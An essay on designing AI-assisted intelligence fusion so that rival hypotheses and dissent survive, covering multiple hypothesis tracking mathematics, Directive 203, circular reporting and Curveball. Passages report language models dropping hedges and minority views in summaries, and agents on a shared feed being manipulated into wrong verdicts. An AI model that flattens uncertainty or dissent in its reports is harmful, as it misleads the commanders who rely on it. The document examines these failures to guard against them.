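# Designing AI intelligence fusion to preserve rival hypotheses and dissent

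## What intelligence fusion does and where alternatives drop out

Intelligence fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one account of a situation. Armed forces and intelligence agencies do it because no single source covers much. A radar records that something moved, a photograph shows roughly what it was, and an intercepted phone call may hint at why. The person who has to act on these reports can rarely go and look. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making.

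Evidence about an adversary usually fits two or more rival hypotheses, at most one of which can be true. Somewhere between the sensor and the commander, people and software choose among them, and the commander often sees only the hypothesis they chose. Human analysts did this long before AI, but AI systems now do more of the work of combining evidence, and they do it quickly and in fluent prose. A commander may therefore receive one confident account and have no way of knowing that a different reading was available an hour earlier. Engineers, agencies and researchers have proposed or built a range of measures to preserve the other readings. For each measure, the hard question is whether it gives the commander an independent second opinion or only appears to.

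### The path of a report

US joint doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) summarises it, has intelligence staff plan what to find out, collect and process the information, analyse it and write it up, deliver the result to those who need it, and review how well the work served them. An individual report follows a simpler route. A sensor or a human source collects it. Processing makes it usable, for example by turning radar echoes into detections or a recording into a translated transcript. Fusion combines it with other reports, and an analyst assesses what they mean together. The commander then receives the assessment on a display or in a briefing and makes a decision.

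Engineers have a standard map of the fusion step, the JDL model, which a panel of the US Joint Directors of Laboratories conceived in the late 1980s. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who helped to develop it, define data fusion as "combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything from a radio pulse to a war. The model sorts the estimates into levels:

- Level 0 covers signals and features, such as the pulse pattern of a transmitter.
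- Level 1 covers individual objects: where a vehicle is, how fast it is moving, what type it is.
- Level 2 covers relations, for instance that forty vehicles belong to one battalion.
- Level 3 covers courses of action and outcomes, for instance that the battalion is about to cross a river.
- Level 4 covers the fusion system itself, including whether its sensors line up with one another.

The material at Levels 0 and 1 is mostly numerical, which makes it easy to combine. If two radars measure the position of one vehicle with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the best combined estimate weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, and its own variance is $1/(1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2)$. Two radars that are each typically off by 100 metres give a joint fix that is typically off by about 71. The formula holds only if the errors are unrelated. If both radars rely on the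 same faulty survey point, combining their measurements does not reduce the error that point causes.

Written reports don't combine this way. An agent's "they are going to attack" and an attaché's "it's the usual exercise" have no midpoint, so somebody has to judge which to believe, or how far. Steinberg and colleagues caution against separating numerical and symbolic fusion too sharply. Numerical methods can assess whole situations, and machine learning may do so directly from measurements, skipping the levels between. This is efficient, but it removes intermediate results that a person could have inspected.

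Language models now do part of the reading and writing in the second kind of fusion. They search, translate and summarise reports, and draft conclusions. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), developers are already building, testing or selling language-model agents for data fusion and battlefield management. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which one system does both kinds of fusion. A commander tells an agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks. The agent searches the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and answers with a probability and its reasons. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude more modestly that the most direct military uses are summarising and generating text. Their evidence is weak, since part of it came from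 asking Microsoft's Copilot about its own applications, and its suggestions changed when they repeated the conversation on another day.

### Exercise, bluff or attack

In an invented case, an airborne radar records a column of about forty vehicles driving from a depot into a forest near a border on three nights in a row. Hills hide part of the road, so every track has a gap. A satellite photographs tents and a field kitchen. The neighbouring government has announced its annual exercise, and a dozen news articles repeat the announcement. In an intercepted call, an officer tells his wife he thinks he'll probably be home in two weeks unless something changes. An agent of middling reliability reports that a military hospital has sent blood supplies forward. The force may be there for the exercise, bluffing to win a concession, or about to attack.

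Tracking software can drop an alternative before anyone reads a report. It has to match detections to objects, and here the gaps in the tracks allow two matches. The three columns may be the same forty vehicles, which went home each morning by a road the radar doesn't cover. That pattern suits an exercise or a bluff. Or they may be three different columns, which would put 120 vehicles in the forest and make an attack much more plausible. If the software commits to the first match, it passes on only the number 40, and nobody who uses its output learns that 120 was possible.

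The next step is selection. An analyst facing thousands of reports reads the ones that a search tool ranks highest. A query about vehicle movements near the border returns the twelve news articles, which all trace back to one government announcement. The agent's report on blood supplies may not appear because it is filed under medical logistics, although it is the strongest evidence of an attack rather than an exercise.

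Summarising can then remove disagreement from the reports that did get through. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using film reviews in which critics contradicted each other on at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films. They write that many existing summarising systems smooth over such conflicts and over-represent the majority. In their own tests, some strong models, including GPT-5, described the disagreement reasonably well unaided, while smaller or differently trained models did much worse. The newest models may well have less of this fault, but a headquarters running a small model on its own hardware could still face it.

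Their remedy takes the decision away from the language model. Software first turns each review into a set of explicit opinions, $K_1$ to $K_n$. It then computes, for every possible overall verdict $\omega$, a total distance

$$D(\omega) = f(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)),$$

where $d$ measures how far the verdict departs from one review and $f$ combines the distances. The verdict with the smallest total goes to the language model, which only puts it into words. This made results steadier across models. It doesn't follow that the method would save a minority hypothesis. Suppose three reports on the border point to an exercise and one to an attack, a mismatch counts as 1, and $f$ is a plain sum. "Exercise" then scores 1 and "attack" scores 3, and the output is "exercise". The rule is at least open to inspection, which a model's internal weighing is not. But films can be good in parts,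 and a column of vehicles cannot be partly an invasion.

Doubt within a single report is just as easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Medical videos differ greatly from signals intelligence, but intercepted calls contain the same sort of talk. The officer's remark to his wife could easily reach the analyst as "officer expects to return within two weeks", which would support the exercise hypothesis. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews related findings, including that models tend to favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. A single word can also hide other explanations. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a surveillance team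 that watches a suspect drive through stop lights and go the wrong way up a one-way street. If an AI tool reports that the suspect drove "evasively", the reader loses the chance to consider whether the suspect was lost or drunk.

Suppose the analyst ranks the remaining hypotheses and arrives at 60% for the exercise, 25% for the bluff and 15% for the attack. A report that gives only "probably an exercise" is accurate, but it omits the figure the commander most needs, because a 15% chance of invasion may justify moving troops. After a series of individually defensible steps, the common operational picture, the command's shared display, may drop even "probably" and show only the label "exercise force" on a symbol in a forest.

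*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief essay by people building a commercial intelligence team, observes that the hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". It proposes that AI tools record these judgments as analysts make them, in structured data that readers can search later. It argues that the judgments must come from humans because a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. The team concedes that it has yet to demonstrate its approach over a long track record.

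### What Directive 203 requires

The United States has a written rule on this subject, Intelligence Community Directive 203. In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. McMahon recounts that Congress responded in 2004 with a law on analytic integrity, which led to the standards now in the directive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current text, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and amended it in 2022.

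The fourth of the directive's nine tradecraft standards covers alternatives. Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially where uncertainty is significant, the matter is complex, or an improbable event would have a large impact. They should also name indicators that would change the odds if detected. In the border case, these might be bridging equipment or stocks of artillery ammunition. The second standard covers uncertainty and defines "likely" as 55–80%, "unlikely" as 20–45% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. An analyst following it would write that an exercise is likely, a bluff unlikely and an attack very unlikely. The directive treats confidence in the basis for a judgment separately, and forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It sets no scale for confidence, and a National Intelligence University research note describes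 agencies using the term inconsistently as a result.

The directive states that significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", but it does not prescribe a form for presenting them. National Intelligence Estimates have traditionally carried dissents in footnotes or in passages that name the agency disagreeing. In the 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the majority view prevailed even though the estimate included the dissent.

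The directive governs finished analysis and has limited reach over earlier steps. Analysts can list only the alternatives that reach them. If the tracking software settled on forty vehicles, even a careful paragraph on alternatives will start from that count. McMahon points out that the directive doesn't explicitly address the role of technology, and he works out what an AI tool would have to do to satisfy the fourth standard. It would need to offer a plausible alternative, state the assumptions behind it, and explain whether the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis made the alternative less persuasive than the main judgment. It would also need citations so the analyst could check the source documents.

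### How far agencies had adopted AI by late 2026

Most of what the public knows comes from officials' speeches. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software in the coming years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that these tools won't do the analysts' thinking but will "help draft key judgments", edit, compare drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. But drafting key judgments seems to require some of the analysts' thinking, since a key judgment puts one hypothesis first and ranks the others below it or leaves them out.

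At a conference that June, the CIA's director spoke of "widespread adoption of AI," promised "smart risks" and faster purchasing, and added that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, expects AI to speed up tasks that take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining its staff (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*).

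Adoption of AI is uneven. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes automated analysis of drone video, NSA software that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, and OSIRIS, a CIA platform that summarises open sources and answers questions through a chatbot. According to the piece, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Clandestine work and rigorous analysis have been harder to speed up. Some insiders want to go further. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently. That would save time, but it would also leave fewer chances for colleagues to object unless someone built pauses back into the process.

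### When two channels agree

The obvious protection against a bad intelligence picture is a second picture to check it against. The Congressional Research Service notes that under US joint doctrine, intelligence should counter deception by confirming earlier analysis using multiple methods. Ellis wants the CIA to buy AI from several vendors, though his stated reason is that no single company should be able to constrain the agency. Whether different vendors' models would make different mistakes is a separate question.

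Independence between channels is what counts. A channel is a complete route from collection through analysis to a judgment that a commander can read, and two channels are independent when an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Independent channels can agree, and often will if both are reasonably accurate. But independence doesn't make a channel accurate, since a coin toss is independent of everything and gives the commander no information.

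The border case can be reduced to whether an attack is coming, with yes and no equally likely at the start and each channel right 80% of the time. If one channel reports no attack, the probability of no attack rises to 80%. If a second, independent channel agrees, the odds become 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is about 94%. If the second channel merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 80% because the second report adds no information. An intermediate case is probably more common. Suppose that half the time the second channel repeats the first, and otherwise it reports independently. Both are then right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so their agreement gives odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%.

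Two teams may write their reports in different buildings but start from the same radar count of forty. They may use different language models that learned from much the same text, or read the same government announcement in two newspapers. A commander with two matching reports can't tell from the reports alone which of these situations applies.

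## Tracking software that keeps several hypotheses open

The radar in the border case recorded only echoes on each scan, and software then worked out which echoes came from the same vehicle. Engineers call this the data-association problem. A new echo may come from an object the software already follows, an object that has just come into view, or something irrelevant, such as a wet hillside or receiver noise. The echo doesn't identify its source, so the software must either pick one immediately or keep several possibilities open until later echoes distinguish between them, an approach called deferred commitment.

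The best-known way to keep several tracking hypotheses open is multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT), which Reid (1979), then an engineer at Lockheed, set out in *An algorithm for tracking multiple targets*. He later told a fellow researcher that he never had a complete tracking program, only enough code to draw the paper's figures (Chong and Reid, 2024, *The Birth of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking*). The practical need came from naval surveillance, where reports of ships on the open ocean were sparse. Position alone often couldn't show which ship was which, so it made sense to wait for a report that described the ship itself. Chong, Mori and Reid tell this history in *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking*, part of the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). The issue's editors, who include long-standing MHT researchers, call MHT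 the leading operational method for tracking many objects. Its uses include airborne radar that detects moving ground vehicles, the kind of sensor in the border case.

### From returns to scored hypotheses

In MHT, a track is a sequence of returns that may all come from one object. A hypothesis is a set of tracks that accounts for every return so far. When a new scan arrives, the software extends each existing hypothesis, called the parent, into several new ones.

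The software starts with gating. For each track, a filter predicts the object's current position and how far off that prediction could be, and the software draws a region called the gate around the predicted point. It rules out matches outside the gate. A lecture by Hendeby and Karlsson (2019), *Target Tracking Le 4*, has an example with three tracks and seven returns. Two returns fall outside every gate, so they can only be new objects or false alarms. One falls inside two gates, so it could match either track.

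A gate is also the first step that can discard a true match. In *ARC-SORT*, Adari (2026) tested a standard gate, nominally wide enough to keep 95% of true matches, on video of team sports. Athletes swerve in ways the motion model doesn't predict, and the HOTA tracking score fell from 77.0 to 71.3. HOTA runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities.

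The software then lists every consistent explanation of the scan, usually under the rule that an object gives at most one return per scan and a return comes from at most one object. Even Hendeby and Karlsson's small example allows 960 explanations, and would allow 8,864 without the gates.

Each explanation gets a probability. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula that Chong, Mori and Reid give is

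$$P(\lambda_k \mid Z_{1:k}) = \frac{1}{C}\,P(\lambda_{k-1} \mid Z_{1:k-1})\;\beta_{FA}^{F}\;\beta_{NT}^{N}\;(1-P_D)^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{D} P_D\,\mathcal{N}(z_i-\hat z_i;\,B_i)$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the new hypothesis and $Z_{1:k}$ stands for all the returns up to scan $k$. The hypothesis labels $F$ of the latest returns as false alarms and $N$ as new objects. It matches $D$ returns to known objects and leaves $M$ known objects without a return.

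- $P(\lambda_{k-1} \mid Z_{1:k-1})$ is the probability of the parent hypothesis before the scan arrived. This term makes the formula recursive, because each scan updates the result of the last one.
- $\beta_{FA}$ is the false-alarm density, the number of spurious returns to expect per unit of area.
- $\beta_{NT}$ is the new-target density, the number of newly detected objects to expect per unit of area.
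- $P_D$ is the detection probability, the chance that the radar picks up an object that is there. Every known object that went undetected costs the hypothesis a factor of $1-P_D$.
- $\mathcal{N}(z_i-\hat z_i;\,B_i)$ is the measurement likelihood, a bell curve that is high when the return $z_i$ lies close to the predicted position $\hat z_i$. $B_i$ sets its width.
- $C$ scales the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

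Suppose a radar is tracking one known vehicle and receives one return, with $P_D = 0.9$, a false-alarm density of 0.001 per square kilometre and a new-target density of 0.0005. If the return lies near the predicted position, with a likelihood of 0.02, "same vehicle" scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. "False alarm, and the radar missed the vehicle" scores 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and "new vehicle, and the radar missed the old one" scores half that. The match therefore has 99% of the total. If the return lies further out, where the likelihood is only 0.0002, the three explanations get about 55%, 30% and 15%. Committing to the match at that point would discard two explanations with a combined probability of about 45%.

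After scoring the hypotheses, the software prunes (deletes) those with low probabilities and merges those that have become practically the same. *Use of Multiple Sensors in Wide-Area Correlation/Tracking of Ships* (Mitzel and colleagues, 1984) describes an early naval system at Johns Hopkins University that did both. When two hypotheses came to agree on every report still in memory, the program added their probabilities and kept the position estimates of the more likely one. After pruning, it rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities were therefore correct only if the true hypothesis was still among those remaining, and there was no way to tell from the probabilities whether it was.

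### Two aircraft cross

Suppose aircraft A and B pass close to each other and then separate, and for one scan either return could belong to either aircraft. The "no swap" hypothesis assigns each label to the return nearest that aircraft's predicted path and scores 0.55. The "swap" hypothesis exchanges the labels and scores 0.45. A tracker that must choose immediately keeps "no swap" and deletes "swap".

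On the next scan the radar gets a cleaner look, and the strength of the echoes fits "swap" three times as well as "no swap". MHT multiplies each parent's probability by the new likelihood:

$$P(\text{swap}) = \frac{0.45 \times 3}{0.45 \times 3 + 0.55 \times 1} \approx 0.71$$

"Swap" now leads, and the software corrects the labels. The tracker that committed early receives the same echoes but has no second hypothesis to compare them with, so it keeps the wrong labels. If A was the hostile aircraft, every later report about it describes the wrong aircraft.

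Waiting helps only if evidence of this kind turns up. If the radar measures nothing but position and both aircraft fly on in straight lines, the odds may stay near 55 to 45 for good. Hard association, which settles on a single best set of matches, also has a bias in just this situation. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, show that MHT's estimated tracks push each other apart when objects come close, so that crossing tracks tend to "bounce" more often than they cross. In their simplest case, two stationary objects stand a distance $d$ apart, measured in standard deviations of the sensor noise, and the software gives the right-hand return to the right-hand object every time. The average estimated distance is then $d + 2\Delta$, with

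$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/4} - d\,Q\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the upper tail of the bell curve. Objects half a standard deviation apart come out at about 1.2.

Mitzel and colleagues follow a longer crossing of two ships on perpendicular courses, with each sensor reporting once an hour. The top-ranked hypothesis is right at first, then wrong, then right, then wrong again. At its lowest, the correct hypothesis ranks fifth, although its probability has barely changed. A program that kept only four hypotheses would have deleted it then. The correct hypothesis finishes first because the program discards reports more than five hours old. Once the confusing reports are gone, the rival hypotheses no longer differ, and they merge. The program ends with the right tracks but never determines which ship produced the confusing reports.

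### Matching at once, or blending

Most trackers decide immediately which returns belong to which tracks. Nearest-neighbour matching, in its usual "global" form, keeps only the best-scoring overall assignment in each scan. According to *Beyond the Survey* (2026), most published video-tracking methods also solve a single assignment problem of this kind.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) averages the possible matches instead of choosing one. It extends a filter that Bar-Shalom (1975) designed for tracking a single object among false returns, which needed only slightly more computation than the standard filter of the time. For each track, JPDA takes every return that might belong to it, weights each by its probability, and moves the estimate to the weighted average. Suppose the two returns in the crossing are 2 km apart, ignoring the pull of the earlier predictions. JPDA puts A 0.9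 km from its likelier return and B 0.9 km from the other, so the estimates are 200 metres apart and neither aircraft is where the software puts it. Engineers call this coalescence. The wider error region records the uncertainty, but "swap" no longer exists as a separate hypothesis, so returns from the next scan can't raise its ranking.

Averaging over every joint assignment also takes much more computation as the number of objects grows. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021), an earlier conference version of the Kropfreiter paper, describes the full calculation as infeasible for more than seven objects, though approximations can handle more. One approximation, belief propagation, computes the averages by passing messages along a graph of the problem. In four simulated scenarios, Kropfreiter and colleagues found that it produced no repulsion and much less coalescence than JPDA.

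*Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals on an O-RAN ISAC Simulation* (2026) tested blending on a small scale by applying JPDA to recorded detections of simulated drones, changing only the association rule. Over ten runs, coverage of the scene rose from 41.5% to 49.9%, but location error also rose in every run. Identity switches fell from 3.0 to 2.3 on average, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small.

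### Keeping the number of hypotheses down

If a second scan were as ambiguous as Hendeby and Karlsson's, the 960 hypotheses would become about 920,000. No computer can sustain this growth, and most of the research since 1979 has been about which hypotheses to delete.

The least harmful way to reduce the number of hypotheses is to split the problem into separate clusters. If twenty pairs of aircraft cross in twenty different places, a joint list needs $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, while twenty separate clusters need two each. This doesn't work when all the targets are close together, as in a column of vehicles.

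Another method is to avoid generating improbable hypotheses. In a k-best search, the software finds only the $k$ most probable hypotheses, generally with an algorithm by the mathematician Katta Murty. Chong, Mori and Reid write that Reid's original version became practical only once such methods existed. The algorithm in Popp, Pattipati and Bar-Shalom's *m-best S-D assignment algorithm with application to multitarget tracking* searches several scans together, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses requested.

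Track-oriented MHT goes further and stores no complete hypotheses between scans. It keeps a tree for each object, whose branches are that object's possible histories, and assembles a complete hypothesis when somebody needs one. Every candidate track $\tau$ has a cost $c_\tau$, the negative logarithm of its likelihood, and the software solves

$$\min \sum_\tau c_\tau x_\tau, \qquad x_\tau \in \{0,1\},$$

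under the condition that no two chosen tracks share a return. After the crossing there are four candidates, since A and B could each continue to either return, but only two pairs of them are compatible. The exact problem is NP-hard, so for large cases the trackers use approximations. The design is efficient, but it delivers one best answer, and finding the runner-up takes a further search.

N-scan pruning, which almost all track-oriented systems use, limits how long rival hypotheses can stay open. The software finds the current best hypothesis, looks back $N$ scans, and deletes every branch that disagrees with it about what happened then. Suppose $N$ is 3 and the three scans after the crossing bring only positions. "No swap" still leads by 55 to 45, so the software deletes "swap", which has a 45% chance of being true, one scan before the informative echo arrives. The columns in the border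 case arrived a day apart. A program with a five-hour memory, like the naval one, would have lost the first column before the second set out, so it could not have weighed the hypothesis of 40 vehicles against that of 120.

### Random finite sets and learned association

Since the 2000s, many researchers have started from a different mathematical object, the random finite set, which treats both the number of objects and their positions as uncertain. The simplest filter in this family estimates only how many objects to expect in each area. It doesn't track identities, so it can't confuse them, but it also can't follow a particular vehicle. Later versions restored identities and, with them, something like Reid's hypotheses. Brekke and Chitre (2018), in *Relationship between Finite Set Statistics and the Multiple Hypothesis Tracker*, showed that under Reid's assumptions the exact set-based solution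 differs from his only in how it treats new objects.

The computing load came back as well. *GPU-GLMB* (Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues, 2025), which the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored, measured it for a filter of this kind. The study copied one vehicle's GPS track with small delays to simulate a convoy, then varied the convoy's length and the maximum number of hypotheses. With up to ten vehicles, the count was off by less than 2%. With twenty vehicles and too low a limit, the error reached 10%, or two vehicles, but it fell again when the limit rose to 100 hypotheses. A powerful server graphics chip kept up with ten scans a second throughout, while an ordinary server processor fell behind with five or more vehicles, whatever the limit. A small graphics chip that could sit beside a sensor in the field kept up only with few vehicles and a limit of five hypotheses, a setting at which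 counting errors increased. The choice of hardware can therefore determine whether the software keeps an alternative hypothesis. The simulation contained no false alarms, so tracking vehicles on a real road would be harder.

Learned association replaces hand-written scoring with a neural network trained on examples to match detections that belong together. In results that Adari collected for DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers who look alike and constantly cross paths, the leading trained systems scored 69 to 70 HOTA. Adari's tracker, which needs no training, scored 62.1. The trained systems are slower. Two of them have reported speeds of 2 and 13 frames a second, compared with about 50 for Adari's on a laptop, though the hardware and videos differed.

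Adari's tracker also defers some identity decisions, a practice that common video trackers had dropped. Those trackers fix every identity when people cross, which is when the view is worst. Adari's tracker checks how much the total matching score would fall if two people exchanged labels. If the drop is below 0.2, it saves a description of how each person looked before they met and compares it with how they look afterwards. Thirty frames after the last ambiguous one, it exchanges the labels if the evidence is against the original decision. This added 1.0 HOTA on both DanceTrack and a sports test set, and took about 0.6 milliseconds a frame. In a check against the true identities in the sports validation videos, 11 exchanges were demonstrably right and none demonstrably wrong. Deferral therefore takes little computing time if the software reserves it for close calls, but the gain is modest,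 and trained systems still score much higher on DanceTrack.

Neural networks can also prune hypotheses. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to discard unlikely hypotheses before a conventional filter tracks with the rest. It also describes transformers as often hard to interpret. Reid's formula at least gives a number that shows why a hypothesis was discarded, whereas a network may leave nothing an analyst could check.

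### What the surviving hypotheses leave out

A tracker that holds a hundred hypotheses may pass on only one. Brekke and Chitre point out that the output in Reid's paper was the whole collection, with probabilities, and that the paper never mentions picking the best. Later systems usually display only the most probable hypothesis. How to show the others to an operator is a separate design problem, but they are often lost earlier, on the link between two computers. The first trackers that shared work across a network sent each other all their hypotheses, which took more bandwidth than sending the raw measurements. According to Chong, Mori and Reid, almost all practical systems now send only one, and these systems need further corrections to avoid counting a measurement twice. In the border case, the 120 could be lost on such a link even though the tracker still holds it.

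Some explanations never enter the tracker's list of hypotheses. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) notes that a tracker working from point detections can't use anything the detector left out. An echo below the detection threshold therefore supports no hypothesis. Radar designed to detect moving vehicles misses those that have stopped. Two aircraft in tight formation may return a single echo, which breaks the rule that a return comes from one object, so none of the standard method's hypotheses is correct. The formula still gives these wrong hypotheses probabilities that add up to 100%, because $C$ normalizes them.

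Some newer set-based filters offer a partial remedy by keeping a running estimate of undetected objects. If the estimate is ten undetected vehicles on a road and the radar detects 90% of the vehicles present, one empty scan reduces the estimate to one. If a hill hides the road from the radar, the detection probability is zero and the estimate should stay at ten, but it will do so only if the filter's detection model includes the hill.

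The border case also shows how much can depend on a single setting. On the second night the radar detects forty vehicles leaving the depot. The probability that all of them are new includes the new-target density as a factor forty times, so halving that density makes the hypothesis $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times less probable, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The formula treats a column under one commander as forty unrelated arrivals, and that alone can make its probabilities extreme.

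The surviving hypotheses also share the same returns, motion model and assumptions about detection, so they aren't independent checks on one another, and a misaligned radar distorts all of them. A tracker with a long enough memory and sensible settings could keep both 40 and 120 open, and an analyst would be much better off with both. But its hypotheses cover only which vehicle produced which echo, so they don't include exercise, bluff or attack as reasons the vehicles were sent.

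## Tracing reports back to shared sources

Suppose that in the border case the headquarters gives a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that the force has orders to attack. Three reports of such orders then arrive: one from the agent's handler, one from an allied intelligence service and one in an AI system's daily summary. Each is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each on its own multiplies the odds by four. If the three are independent, the odds become

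$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4\times 4\times 4 = 16$$

to 1, a probability of about 0.94. But the allied service may have got its report from the same agent, and the AI system may have summarised the allied report. In that case the headquarters has three copies of one report, only one factor of four counts, and the probability is 0.50.

Reports often share some but not all of their errors. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for this case. If $k$ reports have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, three matching reports are worth 1.5, so the odds rise by a factor of $4^{1.5} = 8$ and the probability reaches 0.67. At that correlation, even a thousand reports would be worth less than two independent ones. *Epistemic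 Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that the discount is exact under those assumptions. For written reports it is a rough guide at best, because nobody has measured how strongly the errors of sources such as an attaché and a newspaper are correlated.

### How one observation becomes many

Engineers call the error double counting, or data incest. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three causes in sensor networks. Two data streams may share random disturbances, they may use the same map or starting estimate, or one may already contain the other's measurements.

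The third cause can reinforce itself. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two estimators that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating whatever it receives as new information. If both start with a copy of one radar fix that is typically off by 100 metres, after ten exchanges they report a typical error of about 8 metres, although no sensor has taken a new measurement.

Intelligence services can do the same with written reports, which is called circular reporting. If several services unknowingly rely on the same source and exchange reports without naming it, their reports seem to confirm one another. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the official US inquiry's 2005 account of the intelligence on Iraq, gives this as one reason why Western services appeared to agree that Iraq was a serious threat. It also found that when daily briefings returned to a topic, they seemed to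 confirm earlier reporting, even if every item came from the same source.

### Curveball

The best-known case is an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies the service as Germany's. The service refused to let Americans question him and passed its notes to the human-intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that branch sent out almost 100 reports from him. It made no attempt to check his honesty, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought validating sources was the analysts' job.

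Earlier assessments had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that it had them, and attributed its judgment on the mobile facilities to multiple sources. There were four sources, three of whom had supplied only one report each. One of these three later took his statement back. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. A foreign service never revealed the identity of the third. The fourth source was Curveball, whose reporting the CIA formally withdrew in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

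The apparent breadth of the evidence also made a warning seem less important. In autumn 2002 the foreign intelligence service's representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. According to the WMD Commission, the division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the case. Curveball's reports on biological weapons also influenced analysts of chemical weapons, who had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme until his reports led them to reconsider.

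An accurate count of sources would have shown readers how narrow the estimate's basis was, but it would not have exposed Curveball's lie. CIA analysts knew of several warnings about him, including satellite images of a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used, and they dismissed the wall as possible Iraqi deception.

### Language models and repeated claims

Language models can also mistake copies for confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when shown one news report and 90% when shown three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note, accepting none of the claims, including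 the true ones.

More capable models are better at recognizing when reports share a source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models five web pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 cases, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in none. However, Claude Haiku and Sonnet owed some of their good results to how unreliable the original post sounded, not to tracing. When every page had the same neutral wording and only the citations differed, they accepted most of the claims with a shared origin.

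The risk grows when agents summarise one another, because their agreement becomes easier to see than their shared source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents read from a shared feed. More than half of the agents or their verdicts were wrong about a rumour, whether the group decided by majority vote or by a judge with access to the original material.

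### Counting origins instead of documents

A provenance graph records the ancestors of each report. In the widely used PROV standard, the nodes are pieces of information, the activities that produced them (such as translating or summarising), and the people or programs responsible. Software can follow the links back from a conclusion and count where they end. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, write the two possible counts as

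$$N_{\text{path}} = |P|, \qquad N_{\text{prov}} = |\{\pi(p) : p \in P\}|,$$

where $P$ is the set of routes to a claim and $\pi(p)$ is the origin of route $p$. The twelve news articles in the border case give $N_{\text{path}} = 12$ and $N_{\text{prov}} = 1$.

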